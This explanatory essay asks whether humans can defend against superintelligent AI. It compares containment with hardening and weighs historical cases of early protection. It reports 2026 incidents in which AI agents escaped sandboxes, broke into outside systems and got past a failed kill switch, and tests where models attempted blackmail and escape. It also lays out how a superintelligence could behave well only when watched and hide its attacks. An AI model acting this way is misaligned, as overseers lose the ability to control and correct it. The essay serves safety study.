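# Can humans still defend themselves against AI that is more intelligent than they are?

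## What a fortress against AI would be

Fire codes, aircraft rules and nuclear safety conventions mostly came after fires, crashes and reactor accidents. Adding protection only after harm works for fire because fire does not adapt. Every fire spreads by the same physics, so what investigators learn from one burnt building helps protect others. The same approach may not work against an artificial intelligence more intelligent than its human opponents, which could study their defences, look for a gap and choose when to act.

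A fortress against AI is a set of barriers, built beforehand, that keep a dangerous AI in, or keep it out of what it could harm, without relying on its goodwill. Examples include locks, ciphers, disconnected computers and human guards. People who have thought about such barriers disagree on how strong they could be, and some think the project is hopeless.

### The attacker

A superintelligence is an AI that performs far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine". Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, which would design better ones still. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

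In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took up Good's idea and distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. Vinge admitted that strong superhumanity is hard to describe, but suggested imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. A thousand years of living as a dog might not add up to one human insight. Given enough time and people, defenders could at least understand the moves of an attacker that was merely fast, but they might not recognise an attack by a strongly superhuman one even if they were looking straight at it.

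Greater ability does not by itself make an AI hostile. A rogue AI acts against the wishes of its developers and society and resists being stopped, and it does not have to be superintelligent. A superintelligence that obeys its owner can still be dangerous if the owner asks for something terrible.

Security engineers judge a defence by using a threat model, which states what they assume the attacker can do. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from every outside network, is close to perfect against an attacker who can only send data over the internet. It is much weaker if an employee might plug in an infected memory stick. Attackers with only human intelligence have already crossed an air gap with the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

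In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the American research institute RAND also treat superintelligence as one more threat model, "extraordinarily capable but still bounded". They borrow the usual parts of security engineering. At the bottom are security primitives, basic building blocks that rest on physics or mathematics, such as a cipher. Protocols fix how the primitives work together, and practices keep the protocols usable for real people. A smarter attacker would presumably go for whichever of these is weakest, for example by targeting the clerk who holds the key if the cipher is sound.

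### Where the wall can stand

Containment puts a barrier around an AI to stop it from acting outside the place where it runs. A developer might keep the model on a machine with no network connection, limit how much output leaves the room, and require two people to approve whatever does. Hardening protects the potential targets instead, making infrastructure, software, bodies and institutions harder to harm. Examples include repairing flaws in the software that runs a power grid, vaccinating people, and a bank's rule that no single phone call can release a large payment.

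Containment protects the public only if everyone who has a dangerous AI contains it. One careless laboratory can undo the work of all the careful ones, and so can a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and puts them on the internet. Hardening avoids that problem because it makes a target harder to attack no matter who runs the attacking AI or why. But it requires defending a whole society instead of watching one perimeter around an AI. Defenders would need to find the weak spots among water works, hospitals, weapons stores, cars that accept software updates and a great many officials with passwords before the attacker does. They would also have to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

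Alignment, the attempt to make an AI want the right things, is separate from building a fortress. If alignment succeeded completely for one AI, nobody would need a fortress against that AI, though they might still need one against somebody else's. The advantage of a fortress is that its builders do not have to know what the AI wants.

The line between confinement and alignment was less clear in the early literature. Vinge counted rules built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, as a form of confinement, but most researchers would now call them alignment. Vinge doubted such rules largely for commercial reasons. Rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. The same worry applies to physical isolation. An AI with no internet access is worth less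 to its owner than one that can book flights and write to suppliers, so there will be steady pressure to allow it some access.

How much defence is enough also depends on what it costs. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. Suppose an attacker can find a flaw in a widely used program for $1,000, and the program's maintainers can find and repair it for $500. The defenders have the advantage, provided the maintainers look first. But if a thousand organisations must then each spend $500 installing the repair, the defenders spend more than $500,000 in total, and the attacker needs only one organisation that has delayed installing it. Better AI changes all of these figures, but it's not obvious which side benefits, since both can use it.

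### Building in time, and building well enough

People arguing about defence against AI often confuse whether defences will be built in time with whether they would work. The first question depends on politics, money and attention, and the evidence on it is mostly historical. The second depends on mathematics, engineering and human psychology, and political will cannot make up for a design that doesn't work. Someone could consistently believe that good defences are possible but nobody will pay for them, or that people will spend a great deal on defences that a superintelligence would quickly get through.

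Vinge answered both questions pessimistically, with a separate argument for each. On timing, he argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that somebody else makes it first. On strength, he called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

Much of the disagreement about timing concerns warning shots. A warning shot is an event, harmful or not, that reveals a larger future danger while there is still time to act. An AI caught trying to copy itself out of a laboratory would be one, even if the attempt failed. Such an event might frighten governments into building defenses, and it might expose a specific weakness, but it would not show that the repaired defenses could stop a more capable AI. There may also be no warning. Vinge thought the decisive event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

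An unrecoverable failure is one after which the defenders can no longer correct their mistake. People can learn from even terrible losses, as they have in aviation, as long as someone is still able to investigate and change the rules. If the first serious failure against a superintelligence were unrecoverable, the defenders would have no earlier serious failure to learn from and no chance to correct their defenses afterward.

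### Early plans for confining a smarter machine

The engineer Eric Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat, but argued that people could use them safely by confining them with rules or physical barriers and examining their results. Vinge answered with a thought experiment. You are locked in your house with a narrow data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Ten years of your thought would take a little over five minutes on the masters' clock. Vinge's point was that the machine's useful output, which is the reason for keeping it, also gives it a way to escape. The story assumes that the masters act on advice they haven't properly checked, and patient masters could refuse to do that.

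In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" singularity, in which people create the AI inside a simulated world and observe it before deciding whether to let it affect ours. He concluded that a perfect seal is impossible or at least pointless, because observing the AI lets information out. Information about humans must not leak in either, he added, since an AI could use it to work out what would persuade them. The approach still seemed worthwhile to him for early, weaker systems. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) formally defined the "AI Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure, which he wrote "might delay" harm. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered limiting what the AI does instead of strengthening its enclosure. They studied the oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering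 questions, and found considerable difficulties in controlling even that.

### What machines can do in December 2026

AI ability is very uneven at present. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, discovered with the company's model Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gave its length as more than 250,000 pages. That is too long for anyone to check by reading, but Alpöge had supplied the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checkers had accepted it. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in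 the original files could not reach them. Engineers can use similar methods, called formal verification, to produce a computer-checked proof that a program or hardware design meets a written specification.

AI models have done less well at office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks drawn from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An October round had included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. So no superintelligence exists yet, if the word means superiority at nearly all intellectual tasks. But an AI could become far better than any human at one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, while still writing poor research articles, and a threat model based on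 its average ability would miss this.

### Five views

Some argue that learning from harm fails against a smarter adversary, because the defenders may not survive the first attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that physical and mathematical limits can support reliable safeguards even against a superintelligence. Others conclude from a proof in the theory of computation that containment is impossible in principle. Advocates of hardening would put the effort into society instead of the machine. One of them, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence, especially decentralised ones. Some believe that humans will be too slow whatever they build, so AI systems must do the defending.

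## Whether protection has come only after harm

Fire codes and aircraft rules suggest that people protect themselves against a technology only after it has hurt someone. This generalization combines three claims of very different strength, given here from strongest to weakest. The harm claim is that nobody builds a defence until a danger has done some damage. The evidence claim is that people can act before any damage, but only once clear evidence shows that the danger is real. The feedback claim is that people can start as early as they like, but their defence won't work unless they can try things out, find their mistakes and correct them.

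The three claims have different consequences for AI. If the harm claim is right, society will take no serious action until an AI has injured people. If only the evidence claim is right, a convincing laboratory demonstration might be enough. If only the feedback claim is right, defenders can begin at once, but they need a survivable way to find out where their defences are weak.

### Defences that came early

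Protection has come before harm in several cases. In February 1975, for example, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. As far as anyone knew, it had made nobody ill. Biologists had already voluntarily put off certain experiments because they feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. At Asilomar they agreed to resume most of them under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab.

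The Y2K repairs are a plainer case of protection coming before harm. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew the exact date the failures would start and could trigger them early by setting a test machine's clock forward. Companies and governments spent years fixing their programs, and the date passed with only minor faults. Some people have since argued that much of the work was unnecessary, because countries that did far less also came through well. Successful precautions often leave this doubt, since when nothing happens it's hard to tell whether they prevented the harm or were never needed.

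States have also acted before harm occurred. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and geopolitics, lists it and the Antarctic Treaty System as agreements that governments negotiated before any major disaster. Neither superpower had stationed such weapons in space, so accepting the ban was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up ground-based missiles would have been.

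The claim that protection has come only after harm is therefore false, but none of these cases looks much like preparing for a superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) judged the Y2K problem easy to address even for people who started late. It classed the risk discussed at Asilomar as one that had already emerged, because an accident could have happened at any time. The biologists also had long experience of handling ordinary dangerous germs, and the diplomats had lived with nuclear weapons for two decades. People seem to find it easiest to act early when the danger is close or resembles one they already know.

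### Warning shots and treaties

Harm doesn't always lead to protection either. The Option Space compared several well-known crises to see when a warning shot leads countries to make agreements, and the results varied widely.

On 28 March 1979 a cooling malfunction, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' errors, caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The American regulator overhauled operator training and emergency planning. The nuclear industry set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and compared their performance, so companies that ran plants badly faced pressure from their peers. Foreign governments read the American reports and reviewed their own rules, but they made no treaty.

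The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government tried to conceal the accident, and admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant measured abnormal radiation two days later and Sweden pressed for an answer. Within five months of the explosion, governments agreed two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The Option Space gives much of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency's staff included nuclear experts and people who could draft a treaty. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree, during the Cold War, on where to meet and whose experts to trust.

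Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it had more influence than seemed likely at the time. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world founded an association modelled on the institute that American operators had set up after the earlier accident.

The ozone layer is the most interesting of these cases because protection came after evidence but before most of the harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. Hardly anyone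 lives under the hole, but measuring it changed minds, and the treaty came in time to prevent most of the skin cancers that the theory predicted.

From such cases The Option Space derived five conditions under which a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement:

- An institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring countries together already exists.
- The cause of the event is clear.
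- The damage crosses borders.
- Governments' interests point the same way.
- Somebody has a workable solution ready.

Three Mile Island lacked the cross-border damage, and it exposed faults in American rules that the United States could fix alone. Chernobyl met all five conditions. So did the ozone hole, partly because the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for CFCs and stopped opposing regulation. COVID-19 did far more damage than any of them, but governments disagreed about whether the virus had come from animals or a laboratory, and rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder. The resulting Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate. It has no direct enforcement authority, and the United States is not taking part.

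The Option Space derived these conditions from a handful of famous cases and used the same cases to illustrate them. It calls the result a rough map, not a predictive model. The 2011 Fukushima accident shows why. It received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the atomic energy agency was still in place, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. The conditions also concern treaties, and a single country can do a lot without one, as the American response to Three Mile Island shows.

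The conditions still give reason to doubt that an AI disaster would by itself produce good defences. Suppose an AI system brings down electricity grids in several countries. Investigators might argue for months over whether the model misbehaved, its owner deployed it carelessly or a criminal misused it. No international body has the position in AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in nuclear power in 1986. Governments' response would depend heavily on which proposals and institutions already existed.

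### When buyers pay for safety in advance

Most everyday protection involves neither treaties nor disasters. People can buy a toaster reasonably confident that it won't electrocute them, because a manufacturer that sold dangerous toasters would soon lose its customers. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has also written a textbook on neural networks, calls this a "safety loop" in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He argues that the loop works well when an accident harms the buyer immediately and visibly. Companies that can foresee buyers' reaction then make the product safe before they sell any. His best example is aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years.

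The loop works badly when the harm comes late, is hard to see, or falls on somebody else. Asbestos and cigarettes take decades to kill, and car exhaust harms people who never bought a car. With refrigerators, the loop first worked and then failed. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Buyers could see that danger, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These were safer in the kitchen but created a much larger problem in the upper atmosphere, which no customer could have noticed and nobody understood for decades. Governments had to step in, although DuPont's self-interest helped, since the company had begun looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier.

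In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen recalls asking the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change would make flying safer. The answer was rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this to show how strong the market demand for safety is in aviation, since so little remains to be done. The example also shows a limit to that demand, since buyers have to put up with a safety measure as well as pay for it, and they will refuse one if the benefit is too small to notice.

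Market-supplied safety also counts against the harm claim, because companies often make a product safe before it has hurt anyone. It fits the feedback claim much better. A toaster maker knows what to guard against because earlier electrical appliances gave people shocks. A new airliner is safe on its first commercial flight partly because investigators have studied the crashes of older ones.

Nielsen thinks the market has already made AI somewhat safer. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned from Twitter users to post racial slurs. Nielsen says the immediate public embarrassment encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways to train their models to avoid such behaviour. But Nielsen expects the market to do much worse with superintelligence, because many of its dangers would stay hidden inside the models for a long time and would be hard to trace to one company.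 A firm whose biological model helps to design a new drug will take credit for the drug, but it's unlikely to take responsibility if somebody else builds on the same know-how to design a weapon.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more hopeful about competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. If so, a careless company can lose recruits it wants before any accident happens. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he concedes that competition also pushes companies to be less responsible. The method also has the weakness that Nielsen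 found in markets, since recruits can reward only the practices that outsiders know about.

### The search for foresight without feedback

Neither treaties nor markets have provided a case in which people succeeded with very little to guide them. AI Impacts looked for such a case. Preparing for advanced AI seems to require complicated predictions about a new kind of threat, decades ahead, with little chance to learn along the way. The group wanted to know whether anyone had ever succeeded at this, and if not, whether people had tried and failed or had never tried.

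The researcher Rick Korzekwa looked into 20 leads from internet searches, friends and colleagues, and a bounty for good suggestions. He spent about 30 minutes on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. Actions scored higher if people took them many years ahead, against a severe and novel threat, without much support from other scientists. They also scored higher if the solution depended on a complex prediction, had few other uses, and gave its makers little feedback while they worked on it. The final score was a weighted average, with the number of years and the lack of feedback together given about two thirds of the weight.

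The physicist Leó Szilárd was the reference case because earlier research had found no better example. In 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction and saw that it could make an explosive. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, most other scientists took little interest for at least five years. In 1939 and 1940 Szilárd persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold research that might help Germany build a bomb.

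These are some of the scores that AI Impacts published:

| Case | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Leó Szilárd's actions on nuclear weapons (reference case) | 7.24 |
| Early warnings about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe, a project to build ciphers that resist quantum computers | 6.80 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 |
| Y2K repairs | 5.76 |
| Asilomar conference (reference case) | 5.70 |
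| Moscow–Washington hotline | 3.90 |

The average score was 5.6, and no case scored higher than Szilárd's. AI Impacts found no clear new example of a prescient action, but thought six cases deserved a closer look. One was Alexander Fleming's warning, in his 1945 Nobel lecture, that people who took too little penicillin could make microbes resistant to it.

Szilárd's patent is a counterexample to the evidence claim, because most physicists at the time would have called the danger speculative. But one person's foresight does not mean that society was protected. AI Impacts assessed how early and how unusual Szilárd's actions were, but left open whether they succeeded. The United States had atomic bombs eleven years after the patent, and the letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 had urged America to pursue them. The evidence claim usually holds for defences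 that whole countries have to pay for. The ozone hypothesis, for example, was correct from the start, but the chemical industry managed to resist it until somebody measured a hole in the ozone layer.

The cases differed from AI most in how much feedback people had to learn from. A high score meant little feedback, and the average was only 3.8, with no case above 7. Even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback had some. Those who prepared for Hurricane Katrina had learned from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss built fortifications in the Alps against an invasion that never came, but they could see from other countries' wars which weapons and tactics worked.

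AI Impacts offered two readings of this. Feedback may be abundant, in which case people preparing for advanced AI will probably find some too, even if they can't yet see where it will come from. Or AI may be a rare exception, which is the view of people who think humanity will get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. The survey can't show which reading is right, because it covered only other dangers. In its examples, the feedback usually came from a smaller event of the same kind or from somebody else's misfortune. A weak hurricane is a fair guide to a strong one, and one fire is to the next, but it's much less clear that this holds for weak and strong AI.

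The method was also rough, as AI Impacts acknowledged. Half an hour is very little time to research something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the ratings were one person's judgement. Korzekwa's high estimates were on average 80% above the low ones, and for more than half of the cases the high estimate was above Szilárd's score, so longer research could easily change the ranking. One case, a 2006 conference on ciphers that could withstand quantum computers, got no score because 45 minutes of searching turned up too little information. The criteria would also give a low score to a timely precaution if most scientists supported it and it had other uses. So the low scores show that the hoped-for achievement is unusual, but not that protection generally comes late.

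### AI developers in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies had to build defences against their own models, so the three claims can be tested on AI itself.

The best-known incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its training.

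OpenAI's pause appears to have been partly a response to harm and partly a precaution. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's own rules class as "Critical". OpenAI acted on this evidence without waiting for Astra to attack anyone. Under the new measures, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alarm is false, and otherwise the process that set it off stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

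*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model attacked a real software project in July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute says that no harm resulted. Its researchers later replayed the scenario to study why the model had done it, so they could learn from the attack without anyone having been harmed.

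On 20 September an OpenAI agent again got past its restrictions, this time while training on search tasks. OpenAI had redirected the agent's internet traffic to an offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the agent found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot service. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with no internet access during frontier training.

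Before the incident, OpenAI had built a barrier and written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The safety case depended on two assumptions, that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. OpenAI admitted in its incident report that its controls had a gap, which it discovered only because an agent had gone through it. The incident fits the harm claim badly, since the barrier came first and an agent that only reaches a chatbot has done little damage. It fits the feedback claim very well, since intelligent people had considered the danger in advance and their written argument for why they were safe was still wrong.

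Eight days after the incident, as part of its response, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI said the rigour of aviation and nuclear power would be hard to match, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of ability. Those industries have also had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from.

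The company also began looking for weaknesses before its models could find them. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, described a campaign to probe OpenAI's research systems for ways a model could get out. It also said that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Whether that is quick enough depends on what the model can do in that time and on whether anyone has noticed that something is wrong.

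Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer acting before harm. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did so to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor had any credible concern that one had occurred.

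That is Anthropic's own account, and even if it is accurate, the company already knew of harm when it decided on the delay. The Hugging Face break-in was public by then, and so was the British test in which one of Anthropic's own models had misbehaved. Amodei also had plenty of evidence about where the technology was heading. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave the drastic speed of AI progress since about that summer as the first of two reasons for slowing down. The delay refutes the claim that protection comes only after harm, but only in a narrow sense, because Anthropic acted before the next model had hurt anyone but after other models had given cause for alarm.

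It's also unclear how much protection a six-week delay can provide. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued during it, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction and argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. The value of the delay depends on what defences Anthropic finishes building by January.

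Earlier in the year Anthropic had also given selected defenders early access to its Mythos model, so that they could search for software flaws before attackers had equally capable tools. OpenAI has since argued for the same approach, and calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may favour those who protect systems. This early action is useful because defenders don't have to guess whether a reported flaw is real. Engineers can check it in the existing program, then write and test a repair before anyone attacks, although repairs have lagged behind discoveries.

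Of the three claims, the evidence supports only the one about feedback, and it supports it as a strong regularity, not a law. AI Impacts' search was too brief to show that nobody has ever built a good defence without feedback. But the successes that people usually cite all involved some way of discovering mistakes, and the AI industry's most carefully argued barrier had a gap that its builders didn't know about. Feedback can come without a disaster. Y2K engineers got it by changing the date on a test machine, and OpenAI now gets some of it by attacking its own containment. But these methods reveal only the weaknesses that today's people and models can find, and a superintelligence might use others.

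## The case that learning from harm fails against a smarter adversary

If defences improve only through feedback, an adversary that could withhold the feedback would be harder to defend against than any hurricane or reactor. Some researchers think a superintelligence would be such an adversary. Their argument runs like this:

1. People can learn from a failure only if some of them survive with the power to act, if they can find out what caused it, and if they have time to repair the fault before the next attack.
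2. A superintelligence that wanted to escape human control would know this as well as they do.
3. It could hide the cause of a failure, by behaving well whenever people were watching or by making its actions look like an accident or somebody else's crime.
4. It could wait until it expected to win. The defenders would then see no weak early attempts, and they would have little time to repair anything once the attack began.
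5. If the attack succeeded, nobody would be in a position to try again.
6. Defences against a superintelligence therefore have to work the first time it seriously attacks them.

The argument assumes that the superintelligence would want to escape and could hide this from people who can inspect its workings. Even if both assumptions are true, the conclusion applies only to attacks by the superintelligence itself. Defenders could still learn from weaker AI beforehand, and most of the serious disagreement is about how much that would help.

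### Problems with only one attempt

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that the usual "reactive approach" of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is unworkable against any existential risk. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People's attitudes to risk grew out of epidemics, earthquakes, wars and industrial accidents, which have happened many times and left most of humanity alive to learn from them. To avoid an existential disaster, people would have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay to prevent them. Bostrom expected that to be hard, partly because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster. Prevention also benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it, so markets will probably supply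 too little.

Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk was the first atomic explosion, in 1945, which some people had worried might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists couldn't settle this by trial and error, so they did calculations and concluded that it wouldn't. This shows that people can get a problem right when they have only one attempt. But those physicists understood the relevant reactions well, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's behaviour changes as it becomes more intelligent.

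Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers an example in which people prepared carefully and failed. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) The French had learned from the First World War, and gave the forts underground railways so that an enemy couldn't easily cut off supplies. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that an invader would need at least three days to cross it, long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes and France fell. The French could lose many small battles and learn from each, but they had only one attempt at the war. They were still luckier than humanity might be against a superintelligence,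 because their allies survived to learn from the defeat and helped free them four years later.

Yudkowsky also warns against counting on a way to correct mistakes afterwards. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, because no one could repair it in person. In November 1982, engineers sent an update meant to protect the ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. An AI's off switch has the same weakness, because people can't use it to correct a mistake that disables it. OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September 2026 incident, although the company still stopped the training run.

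### Why warnings might not help

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that people shouldn't count on a warning shot. A superintelligence wouldn't attack so clumsily that its opponents could shut it down, so any AI disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People may then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could reply that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better one to defend against pandemics.

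Danger also doesn't have to grow in proportion to ability. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. It might do something odd in a laboratory test, which its developers can explain away. By August 2025, AI models had tried to blackmail people and escape from servers in such tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's response as more or less "a collective shrug". That description no longer fits, because in 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic delayed a model. AI developers do respond to some warnings, if only for days or weeks at a time.

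A warning is also much less useful if nobody can find its cause. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers can't trace failures this way, because they grow a model through training instead of designing its parts. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This somewhat understates current practice, since the UK AI Security Institute replayed one model's attack under varied conditions to find out why it happened. But such experiments show which conditions make an attack more likely, which is much less than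 knowing which part to fix.

Their last reason is that governments often respond badly to shocks. Before COVID-19, some experts feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, especially through research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID began this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments, but the work largely continued around the world. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for one.

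### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Even if the warnings are clear and developers respond well, they will have tested every repair on an AI that couldn't defeat them. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with choosing a dictator. To decide whether to give your colleague Bob absolute power over the country, you first make him the pretend dictator of a small town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could throw him out, so you learn little about what he would do in command of an army.

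Researchers could trick the AI into believing that it could take over and see what it does, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick. A more capable one could tell a fake opportunity from a real one, particularly if it had created the real one itself. Researchers might instead try to read the AI's intentions from its internal workings, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how those workings change as the AI improves.

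Other researchers think this overstates the difference between the two situations. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tried it there. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the first Moon landing succeeded after NASA had practised in safer settings that were similar enough for the lessons to carry over. AI developers can likewise learn from failures that don't kill everyone, such as a takeover attempt that they catch.

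Yudkowsky supports the opposing case with a NASA failure. In 1993, NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer spacecraft three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapour had leaked and built up in the pipes during eleven months without gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but this didn't prevent the failure.

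Both stories are true, so anecdotes from spaceflight can't decide the matter. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Sam Marks proposed a more useful view, that each level of AI ability carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can lower that chance substantially. Marks complained that Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but seldom addresses the best arguments that it could work. Yudkowsky's supporters replied that nobody denies people can learn from weak systems, and that the question is whether they can learn enough.

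### The conquest analogy

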